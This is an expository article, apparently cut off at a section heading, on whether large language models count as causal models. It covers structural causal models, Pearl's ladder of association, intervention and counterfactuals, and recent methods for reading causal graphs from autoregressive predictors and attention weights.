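# Whether large language models count as causal models

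## What a causal model is, and four meanings of the question

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A causal model is a mathematical description of what causes what in a system, exact enough to predict what would happen if someone changed part of it. Engineers call most of today's text generators "causal language models", but researchers who study causation mean something else by "causal" when they ask whether such a network is, or contains, a causal model.

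### How a language model produces text

A language model gives a probability to every string of tokens. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, write that probability as a product with one factor for each token:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". For the text "The ground is wet", the factors are the probability that a text opens with "The", the probability of "ground" after "The", the probability of "is" after "The ground", and so on. One more factor, left out here, gives the probability that the text then ends. The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution, and a particular model supplies the probabilities. A model that computes each factor from all the earlier tokens is autoregressive. Training adjusts the network's weights,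 of which large models have billions, until the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of text get high probabilities.

Most large language models compute these probabilities with a transformer, the design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. At every position, each layer adds two outputs to the list. One comes from an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and the other comes from a small two-layer network, which works on that position alone (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, *The Hydra Effect*, 2023). Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the list at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by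 raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

Attention is the only step in which positions exchange information. For each position, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update a position, it compares that position's query with the keys of the positions it may read, then averages their values, giving more weight to better matches. In "The sprinkler was on, so the ground is", the last position might give a large weight to "sprinkler", and the information from that position could make "wet" more probable as the next token.

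The network outputs a list of probabilities, and a separate step picks the token. A program can take the most probable token every time or draw one at random. An example in Hugging Face's *Causal language modeling*, a guide to a widely used software library, limits the draw to the 50 most probable tokens, and within those to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to 0.95. The program then appends the chosen token and runs the network again on the longer text, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. Raschka's *causal attention* also describes this loop. The network computes the same probabilities whenever it gets the same text, so all the randomness comes from the draws.

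### What engineers mean by "causal"

In control theory, a system is causal if its output depends only on past and present inputs. Neural-network engineers use the word the same way. *WaveNet* (2016) describes a network that generates raw audio using "causal convolutions", which prevent the prediction for each instant of sound from depending on later instants. *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining* (2019) calls the task of predicting a word from the words before it "causal language modeling". It contrasts this with masked language modeling, in which the network fills in blanked-out words and may use the text on both sides of the gap.

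A transformer keeps to this order by means of a causal mask. During training the whole text is present at once, so without some restriction the network could simply copy the next token instead of predicting it. The mask limits position i to positions 1 through i. *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) writes the attention output at position i as

Σ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ) vⱼ ÷ Σ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ)

where q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, sim measures how well a query matches a key, and both sums run over j from 1 to i and stop there. In *Attention Is All You Need* the same effect comes from setting the score of every forbidden pair of positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. The mask also saves work. When a new token arrives, the activations at earlier positions stay as they were, and, as *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) explains, the program need not compute them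 again.

"Future" here means later in the text. In the sentence "The ground was wet because the sprinkler had been on," the effect comes before the cause, so the mask lets the model use "wet" when processing "sprinkler" but not the reverse. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) calls a model causal if each element of its output depends only on inputs at the same position or earlier. A network can meet that definition whatever its sequences are about. Because the mask only restricts reading order, a claim about causes needs a different definition.

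### Structural causal models

*Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) calls its subject "the science of understanding the consequences of interventions". The field has several competing formalisms. The one used repeatedly in work on language models is the structural causal model (SCM), developed mainly by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model (SCM) as having four parts: the variables under study; background variables, or noise terms, whose values come from outside the model; a function for each studied variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and its noise; and a probability distribution over the noise. Pearl (2019), in *Causality*, compares each function to an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand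 side determines the left-hand side and not the other way round.

The field's stock example is a sprinkler. The version here has four yes-or-no variables and takes its probabilities from *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why* (2025). One set of equations that yields those probabilities is:

- clouds = U₁
- rain = clouds and U₂
- sprinkler = U₃ if there are clouds, U₄ if there are none
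- wet ground = (rain or sprinkler) and U₅

The U's are independent noise terms that are "yes" with probabilities 0.5, 0.6, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. So half of all days are cloudy. It rains on 60% of cloudy days and never on clear ones. The sprinkler runs on 10% of cloudy days and 70% of clear days. Water from either source wets the ground 90% of the time; otherwise, a parked car might be covering the spot.

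The causal graph of this SCM has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect: from clouds to rain, from clouds to sprinkler, and from rain and sprinkler to wet ground. *Probabilistic Causal Models*, an online textbook chapter on artint.info, defines one variable as a direct cause of another if intervening on it, with everything else held constant, can affect the other. By this test, an arrow goes from rain to mud but not from mud to rain, since making mud does not produce rain. A missing arrow is also a claim, so leaving out the one from sprinkler to clouds asserts that nobody can change the weather by adjusting the sprinkler.

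Suppose someone looks out of the window and sees that the sprinkler is off. This makes clouds more likely, because 75% of days with the sprinkler off are cloudy, compared with 50% of all days. When the sprinkler is off, the ground is wet with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 on a cloudy day and is never wet on a clear day. The probability of wet ground, given that the sprinkler is off, is therefore 0.75 × 0.54 = 0.405. Updating probabilities after observing a value is called conditioning.

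Now suppose somebody switches the sprinkler off, whatever the weather. This is an intervention, written do(sprinkler = off). It replaces the sprinkler's equation with "sprinkler = off" and leaves the other equations alone. In the graph, this deletes the arrow from clouds to sprinkler. The sprinkler's state then tells us nothing about the sky. Half of all days are still cloudy, so the probability of wet ground is 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27. Pearl makes the same point about a sprinkler that is on. We can infer from seeing it on that it probably did not rain, but not from turning it on ourselves. A power cut that happens regardless of the weather would also be an intervention, because an intervention doesn't have to be a human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that it is a causal process that comes from outside in the right way.

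The gap between 0.405 and 0.27 is due to the clouds, which are a confounder, or common cause, because they influence both the sprinkler and, through rain, the ground. With the sprinkler on, the probability of wet ground is 0.9 whether one sees it on or switches it on. Simply comparing days with and without the sprinkler would therefore give an effect of 0.9 − 0.405 = 0.495, when the true effect is 0.9 − 0.27 = 0.63. The comparison underestimates the effect because rain is more likely on days when the sprinkler is off.

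A confounder can also reverse the sign of an effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a case in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and only resistant patients develop a certain symptom. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the patients with the symptom and 10% of the rest. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones, because most of the people who got the drug were likely to live anyway. If every patient had to take the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody could take it.

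A counterfactual concerns a particular case in which something has already happened. Today the sprinkler was on and the ground was wet. Would the ground have been wet if the sprinkler had been off? The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a three-step procedure for answering such questions. The first step uses the facts to narrow down the noise terms. The ground got wet, so no car covered the spot. The sprinkler was on, so clouds were unlikely (12.5%), and the chance that it also rained was 0.125 × 0.6 = 0.075. The second step sets the sprinkler to "off" by intervention. The third runs the remaining equations with today's noise. The ground is then wet exactly if it rained, so the probability that it would have been wet is 0.075.

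That figure depends on the equations as well as the probabilities. Suppose one noise term determined whether the ground gets wet on days when the sprinkler runs, and a separate one did so on days when only rain falls. Each observational and interventional probability above would stay the same, but the counterfactual answer would drop to 0.0675, because a spot the sprinkler could reach might still have been sheltered from the rain. Answering a counterfactual question therefore requires an assumption about the mechanism, which observational and interventional frequencies don't provide.

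### Three levels of question

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them.

| Level | Pearl's example | The sprinkler example | Probability of wet ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | "What does a symptom tell me about a disease?" | Somebody sees that the sprinkler is off. | 0.405 |
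| Intervention (doing) | "What if I take aspirin, will my headache be cured?" | Somebody switches the sprinkler off. | 0.27 |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" | The sprinkler was on and the ground was wet. What if it had been off? | 0.075 |

A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer interventional and associational ones, but the reverse does not hold. Sales records alone cannot show what would happen if a shop doubled its prices, because the circumstances that led to past price rises may also have affected sales. A controlled trial cannot show how the particular patients who took a drug would have fared without it, because nobody can repeat the trial on the same patients under the same conditions. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher level.

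Pearl placed deep learning at the level of association. In his account, a system stays at that level as long as it optimizes some property of the observed data "while making no reference to the world outside the data", however sophisticated that property is. A network trained to predict recorded text seems at first to fit this description, which is one reason people ask whether language models count as causal models.

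### Having causes and representing them

A structural causal model (SCM) is a representation of a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines causal models as mathematical models that represent causal relationships within a system or population, and illustrates them with a gas grill. One equation sets the flame equal to the gas level times the state of the igniter. Another sets how well the meat cooks equal to the flame times whether there is meat on the grill. These equations represent causes and effects that the grill would have even if nobody had ever written an equation. Only the equations can be faithful or unfaithful to something, because the grill is not a representation. McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* examines questions of this kind, about whether a model is faithful to what it represents.

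Every physical system contains causes and effects, including a thunderstorm or a computer. Only some also represent the causes and effects in another system. A computer running a weather forecast does both. Its chips contain electrical causes, and its program represents atmospheric ones, well or badly. A complete causal account of the chips would not settle whether the program represents the atmosphere accurately, or whether it represents the atmosphere at all.

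It also matters who holds the representation. A researcher can draw a causal graph of a language model, just as one can draw a causal graph of a grill. This gives the researcher a causal model of the network, but it doesn't settle whether the network itself has a causal model of anything.

An experiment by Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, illustrates how much these can differ. In their method, the user draws a causal graph with a short sentence for each variable, and a language model supplies the probabilities. To generate a value for a variable, the program gives the model only the sentences for that variable's direct causes and samples from a fixed set of endings. Bynum and Cho did this with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and two graphs over the same sentences. In one graph, the weather influences both the choice between the gym and an outdoor run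 and the runner's later marathon time. The other graph is absurd because it has going to the gym and the marathon time influence the weather.

They drew 1,000 samples from each graph, and each set of samples had the correlations that its graph implies. Holding the weather fixed weakened the link between gym and marathon time where the weather was a common cause, and strengthened it where the weather was a common effect. GPT-2 was the same network throughout, and the difference in causal structure came from the user. So if text that a language model helped to generate has a causal structure, that is poor evidence that the network represents that structure.

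### Four readings of the question

The question whether a language model is a causal model can mean four things.

Calling a large language model a causal model can mean that *the generating process is causal*. In this process, the program computes probabilities for the next token from the earlier tokens, draws a token at random, and adds it to the input. The claim is that an SCM with tokens as variables and the random draws as noise terms describes this process correctly. The evidence would be the program itself and experiments that overwrite a token partway through and record how the continuation changes. The generating process is different from the source process, which is the people and events that produced the training text. The wet ground may be among the causes of a gardener writing "the ground is wet", but when a language model produces the same sentence, the immediate causes are its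 weights, the preceding tokens and a random draw.

Another claim is that *the network's computation has a causal graph*, with activations as the variables. McGrath and colleagues treat networks this way, but say they are not claiming that networks naturally form causal models of their training data or learn to reason causally. In the relevant experiments, researchers replace an activation during a run and measure the effects downstream. A graph of every activation would be too large to explain anything to a human reader, so researchers often want to know whether a small graph, with a few variables that people can interpret, also predicts the results of these replacements.

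The most ambitious claim is that *the network holds an internal causal model*, meaning that it represents what causes what in some part of the world and uses that representation. Supporting this claim takes evidence of both the representation and its use. If researchers could tell from the activations whether a story's sprinkler is on, that would show that the information is present, but the network might not use it to produce its output. A stronger test would change the activations that represent the sprinkler and check that the network's statements about the ground change while its statements about the clouds do not, as should happen after do(sprinkler = on). This test is hard to apply to ordinary language models because nobody has a full list of the causes behind the training text. Small networks trained on an invented world avoid this difficulty because the researchers wrote that world's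 rules.

Finally, the question can be whether *the model answers causal questions correctly*. The evidence is its replies to questions at each of Pearl's levels, marked against known answers. In the sprinkler example, a model that receives the probabilities and the graph, and then gives 0.405 as the chance of wet ground after somebody switches the sprinkler off, has conditioned on the sprinkler being off when it should have computed the effect of an intervention. If the training text contained the question and its answer, a correct reply may be recall, so a careful examiner changes the names, the numbers and the graph.

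A yes on one of these readings does not imply a yes on the others. An untrained transformer with random weights generates tokens by the same loop as a trained one, and its activations depend on one another along the same connections. Any conclusion about the generating process, or about the graph of the computation in general, therefore applies to it too, even though it has learned nothing about sprinklers or anything else. A network that labels photographs has the same general sort of computation but generates no text. A program that looks up each question in a long list of stored replies can answer correctly without an internal causal model.

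A system can also have an internal causal model that is wrong. Physicians once believed that bad air from marshes causes malaria. This belief was a causal model in the full sense, and they used it. It correctly implied that draining a marsh would reduce the disease, but it also wrongly implied that perfuming the air would.

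## What token order and accurate prediction say about causes

The product of probabilities that an autoregressive model computes somewhat resembles a structural causal model (SCM). Each token has its own factor, which depends on earlier tokens, and a random draw supplies the noise. This doesn't show that earlier tokens cause later ones, even if the predictions are accurate, because the chain rule gives such a product for every order of the variables, including orders that run from effect to cause.

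### Rain and wet ground in two orders

Suppose it rains on 30% of days. The ground is wet on 90% of days with rain and on 20% of days without rain, because of dew or a leaking pipe. Rain causes wet ground, but not the other way around. It rains and the ground is wet on 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% of days, and the ground is wet without rain on 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%, so the ground is wet on 41% of days in total.

Two people each write two words a day in a diary. One writes the weather first ("rain wet"), and a perfect predictor of this diary gives "rain" a probability of 0.3 and then "wet" a probability of 0.9. The other writes the ground first ("wet rain"), and a perfect predictor gives "wet" 0.41 and then "rain" 0.27 ÷ 0.41, or about 0.66. Multiplying each pair of probabilities gives 0.27 for a rainy day with wet ground in both diaries, and the probabilities also match for the other three combinations of weather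 and ground.

Suppose someone hoses the ground one morning, regardless of the weather. The chance of rain stays at 0.3, but the second predictor, given "wet", still puts "rain" at 0.66. That figure is correct when someone finds the ground wet, but not when they wet it themselves. More diary entries would not help, because the predictor already predicts the diary as accurately as possible.

Each factorization also corresponds to an SCM. In one, rain is a noise term, and the ground's state depends on rain and further noise. In the other, wet ground is a noise term with probability 0.41, and rain has probability 0.66 if the ground is wet and 0.05 if it is dry.

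| Probability of | SCM with rain → wet ground | SCM with wet ground → rain |
|---|---|---|
| rain and wet ground on the same day | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| rain, when someone sees wet ground | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| rain, when someone wets the ground | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| wet ground, when someone makes it rain | 0.9 | 0.41 |

A diary can contain only the first two rows, so neither diary is evidence for one SCM over the other. People prefer the SCM with the arrow from rain because they know about rain from other sources.

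The predictor of the weather-first diary happens to give the right answer about making it rain, because the conditional and interventional probabilities are both 0.9. Listing the cause first doesn't guarantee this. In the sprinkler example, where the clouds are a confounder, a perfect predictor of a diary that lists only the sprinkler and then the ground would give wet ground a probability of 0.405 after "sprinkler off", while the interventional probability is 0.27.

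### A graph with every arrow in it

An autoregressive model lets each token depend on all earlier ones. Drawn as a causal graph, the model has an arrow from every token to every later token, or 190 arrows for a text of 20 tokens. Such a graph is complete, meaning that any further arrow would create a loop.

A causal graph can be tested against data because of the arrows it lacks. The sprinkler graph has no arrow from clouds to wet ground, which implies that the clouds give no further information about the ground once we know about the rain and the sprinkler. Weather records could contradict that. A complete graph lacks no arrows, so it implies no such independence, and every possible set of records fits it. The 20 tokens can also be ordered in 20! ways, about 2.4 billion billion, and each order has its own complete graph that fits equally well.

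Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, make the same point about SCMs. If each variable may be any function of all the earlier ones and independent noise, an SCM exists for any ordering of the variables. They add that one order can stand out if the functions and the noise must be simple. Some methods of causal discovery, the field that tries to infer causal graphs from data, rely on such restrictions, but the autoregressive form alone does not impose them.

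Prose presents events in the order the writer tells them, which can differ from the order in which they happened. A news report might open with a bridge closure and mention the cracked girder that caused it in the third paragraph. Medical notes list symptoms before the diagnosis, and crime novels usually describe the death long before they identify the murderer. Writers put the effect first because readers noticed it or because it needs explaining, and words such as "because" and "after" keep the order of events clear. A model trained on such text learns to predict causes from effects as well as effects from causes.

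### Reading text backwards

If next-token training favored the direction from cause to effect, reversing the text should make the training less effective. *LEDOM* (2025) describes a language model that reads from right to left, predicting each token from those that follow it. Its conditional probabilities multiply to the same joint probability as an ordinary model's, so the best achievable loss is the same.

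Reversing the order of tokens can change which ones are uncertain, but not the total uncertainty, as an example from Papadopoulos and colleagues shows. One of the 81 one-digit multiplications, written like "3 × 4 = 12", is drawn at random. In forward order, each factor has probability 1/9 and the digits of the product are then certain, so "3 × 4 = 12" has probability 1/81. In backward order, the final 2 has probability 12/81, since 12 of the multiplications end in 2. The 1 before it then has probability 1/3, the factor 4 has probability 1/4, and the factor 3 is certain. These probabilities also multiply to 1/81.

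Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that a model that has learned the distribution exactly gives a text the same perplexity whether it reads the tokens forward, backward or shuffled. Perplexity is a standard score that is lower when a model gives the actual text a higher probability. They write each conditional probability as the probability of the tokens read so far, including the new one, divided by the probability of those tokens without it. When these ratios are multiplied, everything cancels except the probability of the whole text, which is the same in any reading order.

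In practice, language models predict reversed text almost as well as forward text, but they do much worse on shuffled text. Luo and colleagues trained 27 versions of GPT-2 on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, using three network sizes, three reading orders and three random starting points for each combination. All of them used the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The perplexities of forward and backward models correlated above 0.99 across test passages, though forward models did slightly better and their lead grew with size. Models that read the tokens in a fixed shuffled order did far worse. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the attention steps favoring certain positions, such as neighboring ones.

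Papadopoulos and colleagues had already found that language models predict general web text better forwards than backwards. With a network of about 405 million weights, reversing the order raised the final loss from 2.88 to 2.902 in English (0.76%) and from 2.788 to 2.862 in French (2.65%). The gap widened when the network could see more text at once. They attribute the gap to computational difficulty. Multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so a sequence that gives the primes first is easier to learn than its reversal, although both contain the same information. This difference in difficulty need not match the direction of causation, since a text that gives a product before its factors would be harder to learn forwards.

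In *Reversal Invariance*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the symmetry. He argues that next-token training may fail to capture directional patterns in language, including causal ones, because it assigns the same loss to a corpus and its reversal, apart from relabeled tokens and positions. However, the proof reverses the network's mask along with the text, so the network makes the same predictions as before. With the usual mask, only the best achievable loss has to be equal in both directions, which is why the measured gaps are possible.

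A model can learn the direction of language even when both reading orders have the same optimal loss. A good English model gives "the ground is wet" a much higher probability than "wet is ground the", and it learns this from the ordinary loss. But because Sahasrabudhe's result shows that the optimal losses are equal, comparing them can't reveal which way causes run.

A story told in order of events reads oddly when its sentences are reversed, so reversing whole sentences may be a more promising test than reversing tokens. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) uses GPT-2 to score how irreversible texts are, comparing 100 causal and 100 non-causal texts from each of five text generators. When sentences were reversed, the causal texts were significantly more irreversible in three of the five sets, and the other two showed no significant difference. When individual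 tokens were reversed, the difference had no consistent direction. The paper counted a text as causal if the prompt had asked for a causal one, and it does not present its score as a general measure of causal structure. Recipes and lists of kings also have a fixed order, so a high score may not mean that a text describes causes.

### Prediction as a kind of causation

An accurate predictor does capture a weaker notion of cause, which statisticians call Granger causality. The economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969 that one series of events causes another if the first's past helps to predict the second better than the second's own past does alone. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, describe Granger causality as predictive rather than structural causation.

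In a record that contains only barometer readings and storms, a falling needle Granger-causes storms because it improves the forecast, even though holding the needle still would not prevent a storm. Whether the needle counts as a Granger cause also depends on what else is recorded. If the record included exact measurements of air pressure, the needle would no longer improve the forecast, so it would not be a Granger cause.

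Keeping correlations due to hidden common causes can also improve a model's forecasts. *Causal Local States* (2026), a work on forecasting complex systems, notes that causal-discovery methods try to remove these correlations, and that the graph that best supports prediction from limited data need not be the causal graph. For example, someone who cannot observe air pressure directly should watch a barometer's needle to predict a storm. Next-token training rewards whatever improves prediction, and most of the useful clues in text probably resemble the needle in that they predict things they don't cause. A mention of an umbrella in one sentence, for instance, makes a mention of rain in the next more likely.

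### When order does identify a graph

Order becomes informative with more assumptions. Suppose the tokens are events, and the sequence lists them in the order in which they happened. An arrow can then run only from an earlier event to a later one. Researchers typically add three conditions:

- Causal Markov condition: once we know an event's direct causes, nothing else except its effects gives further information about it.
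- Causal sufficiency: the record includes every common cause of the events in it.
- Faithfulness: if two events are independent, the graph is the reason, and not an exact cancellation.

Faithfulness fails if, for instance, running burns 300 calories and makes the runner eat exactly 300 more. The two effects on weight cancel out, so the data show no link between running and weight.

Under these conditions, we can find the true graph by starting with the complete graph in time order and deleting arrows. We delete an arrow if the earlier event does not help to predict the later one when we already know all the other events before the later one. In the sprinkler example, with the order clouds, rain, sprinkler, wet ground, the complete graph has six arrows. We delete the arrow from rain to sprinkler because rain does not help to predict the sprinkler once we know whether there are clouds. We also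 delete the arrow from clouds to wet ground. The four remaining arrows make up the true graph.

Running the same procedure on the same weather in the opposite order, from wet ground to clouds, deletes only one arrow. The five that remain include one from wet ground to rain and one from the sprinkler to the clouds. Every probability and independence test behind this graph is correct, so the mistake is entirely in the assumed order. Here the wrong order at least produces a warning, because it leaves one more arrow than the right order does, and some discovery methods look for the order that leaves the fewest arrows. With only rain and wet ground, both orders leave one arrow, so there is no warning.

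Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026), in *Models with a Cause*, apply this reasoning to tokens. They prove that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from token sequences that have a temporal order and satisfy standard causal assumptions. They then ask whether transformers learn the statistical properties these algorithms need. Their data come from mixtures of Markov chains. The generator picks a chain at random for each sequence, and within that chain the next token depends only on the current one.

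They test two properties, the conditional independence of tokens and Markov exchangeability. Markov exchangeability means that two sequences are equally probable if they start with the same token and contain the same steps from one token to the next, in any order. For example, A A B A and A B A A would be equally probable, because both start with A and contain one step from A to A, one from A to B and one from B to A.

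The transformers learned both properties in the sense that they ranked the possibilities correctly, not that they matched the exact probabilities. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this initial evidence that language models have suitable biases for discovering causal structure among tokens. The evidence comes from artificial sequences whose tokens were designed to depend on one another. A correct ranking also omits much of the information needed to answer a causal question. With the sprinkler off, dry ground is likelier than wet ground whether someone sees it off or switches it off, so the ranking is the same even though the probability of wet ground differs (0.405 and 0.27).

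Ordinary prose breaks the assumptions almost everywhere. A gardener who writes "the sprinkler was on, so the ground is wet" knew both facts before writing the first word. That knowledge is a common cause of "sprinkler" and "wet", but it is not a variable in the text. The procedure would tend to keep an arrow between the two words because they occur together. The arrow would reflect how the words depend on each other in text. It might match a causal link between a sprinkler and wet ground, but the assumptions give no reason to expect this. A language model's own output is different because the program does produce each token from the earlier ones.

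### Graphs from a predictor's outputs

In event logs and physical measurements, the assumptions are at least plausible, and researchers have tried to infer causal graphs from predictors trained on such data. For series of measurements, Wang and colleagues calculate how much a small change in an earlier value would alter the probability of a later one, square that sensitivity, and average it over the data. They prove that the earlier value is a direct cause of the later one if and only if this average is above zero.

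The theorem needs four conditions besides some technical ones. Hidden influences must not create false links between a variable and things that do not cause it. No effect may occur within a single time step. The window of past values must be long enough to include all the causes, and the data must be faithful to the causal graph. In simulations, a transformer trained to forecast recovered the true graphs about as well as established methods or better. Despite the paper's title, Wang and colleagues say the theorem applies to any model that fits the conditional distribution, not just transformers. Under the theorem's conditions, the past values that such a model's predictions are sensitive to are the causes of the predicted variable.

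*TRACE* (Math and Lienhart, 2026) presents the most developed method for sequences of distinct events, such as the fault codes that a car records. The method first trains a model on many logs with ordinary next-token prediction. It then takes one log and tests, for each pair of events, whether the earlier one helped cause the later one. To block indirect routes, it fills the gap between the two with random events. It then compares the predicted probability of the later event when the earlier one is in place with the probability when a random event replaces it. It averages the difference over many draws and adds an arrow from the earlier event to the later one if the average exceeds a small threshold. The method makes all these substitutions in the model's input and does not intervene on the car itself.

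Math and Lienhart tested the method on simulated sequences of 64 events, with 1,000 possible event types. They determined the true graph by randomizing events in the simulator and checking whether the probabilities of later events changed. They scored the method's graphs by F1, which combines the share of arrows the method drew that are correct with the share of true arrows it found, and is 1 for a perfect graph.

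| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.91 |
| Neural version of Granger's test, on the same predictor | 0.69 |
| Sensitivity of the output to each input (saliency) | 0.67 |
| Shapley values, which share out credit for a prediction among the inputs | 0.60 |
| Attention weights of a separate network | 0.50 |

*Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, the version Math and Lienhart presented at ICML, reports that TRACE beat the strongest alternative by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale, this time on nonlinear simulated systems. TRACE recovers causes in these simulations, not just dependence, because the tokens are the events, their order is the order of causation, and the simulator contains no hidden common cause.

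None of this is guaranteed for a real car. Math and Lienhart applied TRACE to logs with about 29,100 types of fault code and obtained plausible-looking chains of electrical faults. But suppose a weak battery disturbs the camera first and the radar a little later, and the car records codes only for those two faults. An accurate predictor will learn that the radar fault tends to follow the camera fault, and TRACE will draw an arrow between them, even though replacing the camera would not prevent the radar fault. Math and Lienhart recommend treating the graphs as hypotheses for experts to check.

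They also prove that the error in their measure of dependence shrinks to zero as the predictor approaches the true distribution. However, their bound on that error is loose. At a prediction error of 0.05, their formula gives a bound of about 1.1, while the quantity it limits, the information one event gives about whether another occurs, can never exceed 0.69. So the evidence for good results at that reported error level comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

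*SEQ2CAUSE* (Math, 2026) extends the method to whole collections of logs and to outcomes such as breakdowns, and makes a much stronger claim: "Every frontier-scale next-token checkpoint is, for free, a causal discovery engine". The paper argues that a predictor's excess loss, the gap between its predictions and the best possible ones, also limits the causal error, so better prediction brings better causal graphs. This holds only where the events are in time order, nothing relevant is hidden, and the dependences are strong enough to detect. The predictor of the ground-first diary has no excess loss, yet the arrow read from it would run from wet ground to rain. Frontier language models have learned mostly from text that is more like the diaries than like a simulator's log.

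### Graphs from attention and weights

In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) interpret the attention weights in a transformer's last layer as the total effects in a linear SCM whose variables are the tokens. If the first token affects the second with strength 0.5, the second affects the third with strength 0.4, and no arrow runs directly from the first to the third, then the first has a total effect of 0.2 on the third. To separate direct from indirect links, they derive correlations from the attention weights and test which tokens are independent given others. The method allows for some hidden common causes and yields a separate graph for each sequence and each attention head, which is one of several parallel attention computations in a layer.

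Because of the mask, the attention weights form a triangular matrix, with only zeros above the diagonal. After a simple rescaling, any such matrix equals the total-effects matrix of some linear SCM, even if the network is untrained. As with the complete graph, this mathematical match always holds, so it gives no information about a particular network, and the evidence has to come from the experiments.

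Rohekar and colleagues used two existing transformers, one trained on about 132,000 games of Othello and the other on about 2.9 million games of chess. Neither had received the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers gave them sequences of random legal moves, which look very different from games that people play to win, and checked whether the model's next move was legal. They also computed a confidence score for each graph, which is high when the independence tests clearly indicate either dependence or independence.

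The networks produced legal moves more often when the score was high. For Othello sequences of 15 to 22 moves, scores differed statistically significantly between legal and illegal outputs. With the raw attention weights alone, the difference was significant at only one of the tested lengths. When Rohekar and colleagues disabled attention heads, legal-move accuracy fell less after removing low-scoring heads than after removing high-scoring ones.

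The experiments link clear dependence patterns in the attention weights to legal play, and disabling attention heads showed that the network uses the heads in which those patterns are clear. This doesn't establish that the graphs are right, because a sequence that happens to resemble the training games could produce both clearer attention patterns and better moves. In one Othello opening that the paper analyzes, the graph matches the game by linking a move to the earlier move that flipped the disc it needed. One match is weak support for a general method, even in a favorable case like Othello, where the moves are events in time order and fully determine the board. The method recovers dependence among tokens as the network processes them. Rohekar and colleagues say that attention captures associations, which belong to the lowest of Pearl's three levels, and that extracting causal relations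 from them takes further assumptions.

A project that at first appeared to succeed shows most clearly why controls are needed. In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) trained a Mamba network, an alternative to the transformer, to forecast several numerical series at once. They multiplied the network's input matrix by its output matrix and read large entries in the product as causal links. This method seemed to recover the correct causal graphs from simulated data. It also seemed to benefit from data in which the experimenters had intervened, with a significant advantage over a standard statistical method in all 12 settings they tried.

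Lade and colleagues then tested their own result against simpler methods. A plain linear model with the same bottleneck matched or beat the Mamba network on all six simulated datasets. In 42 of 48 further runs, the best of four standard regression methods gave a better graph than the network. In most runs that method was Lasso, a decades-old form of regression that sets weak links to zero. Lasso also gave the best forecasts in all 48 runs. They measured accuracy as the chance that a method ranks a true link above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On Lorenz-96, a simulated weather-like system with a known graph, the Mamba network scored 0.72 and a simple Granger test scored 0.98.

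Most of the advantage from interventions disappeared too. Lade and colleagues had added the data with interventions to the ordinary data, which gave the network more to learn from. When they compared datasets of equal size, about 60% of the advantage vanished. The rest depended on an unusual kind of intervention, overwriting a variable with fresh random noise at every step. When they held the variable at a fixed value, as in do(X = c), only 3 of the 12 settings showed a significant advantage, and the average advantage was close to zero. Even with the random noise, the simple Granger test gained more than the network did in the larger systems. The network was handling corrupted data well, which is useful but unrelated to finding causes.

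The Granger test came first out of six methods scored on real climate data. But the answer key at first included links between El Niño and the Southern Oscillation Index, which are two measurements of the same physical signal. After Lade and colleagues removed those links, the Granger test came last and the Mamba network came first. Only three true links were left, too few for either ranking to provide much evidence about causal discovery.

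These results concern numerical forecasting and one way of reading a network's weights, so they do not refute TRACE, which uses the predicted probabilities. But they make it hard to accept a recovered graph as evidence unless it has been checked against a known causal graph and compared with the output of a simple method given the same amount of data. Few graphs recovered from a language model trained on prose could be checked this way, because nobody has the true causal graph behind the text.

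## When setting a token differs from observing it

Earlier words in a language model's output cause later ones, which is mostly not true of recorded prose. Anyone who runs the model can intervene by overwriting a token. Forcing a token has the same effect on the rest of the text as the model drawing it, but it can have very different implications for the world the text describes.

### Forcing a token in the output

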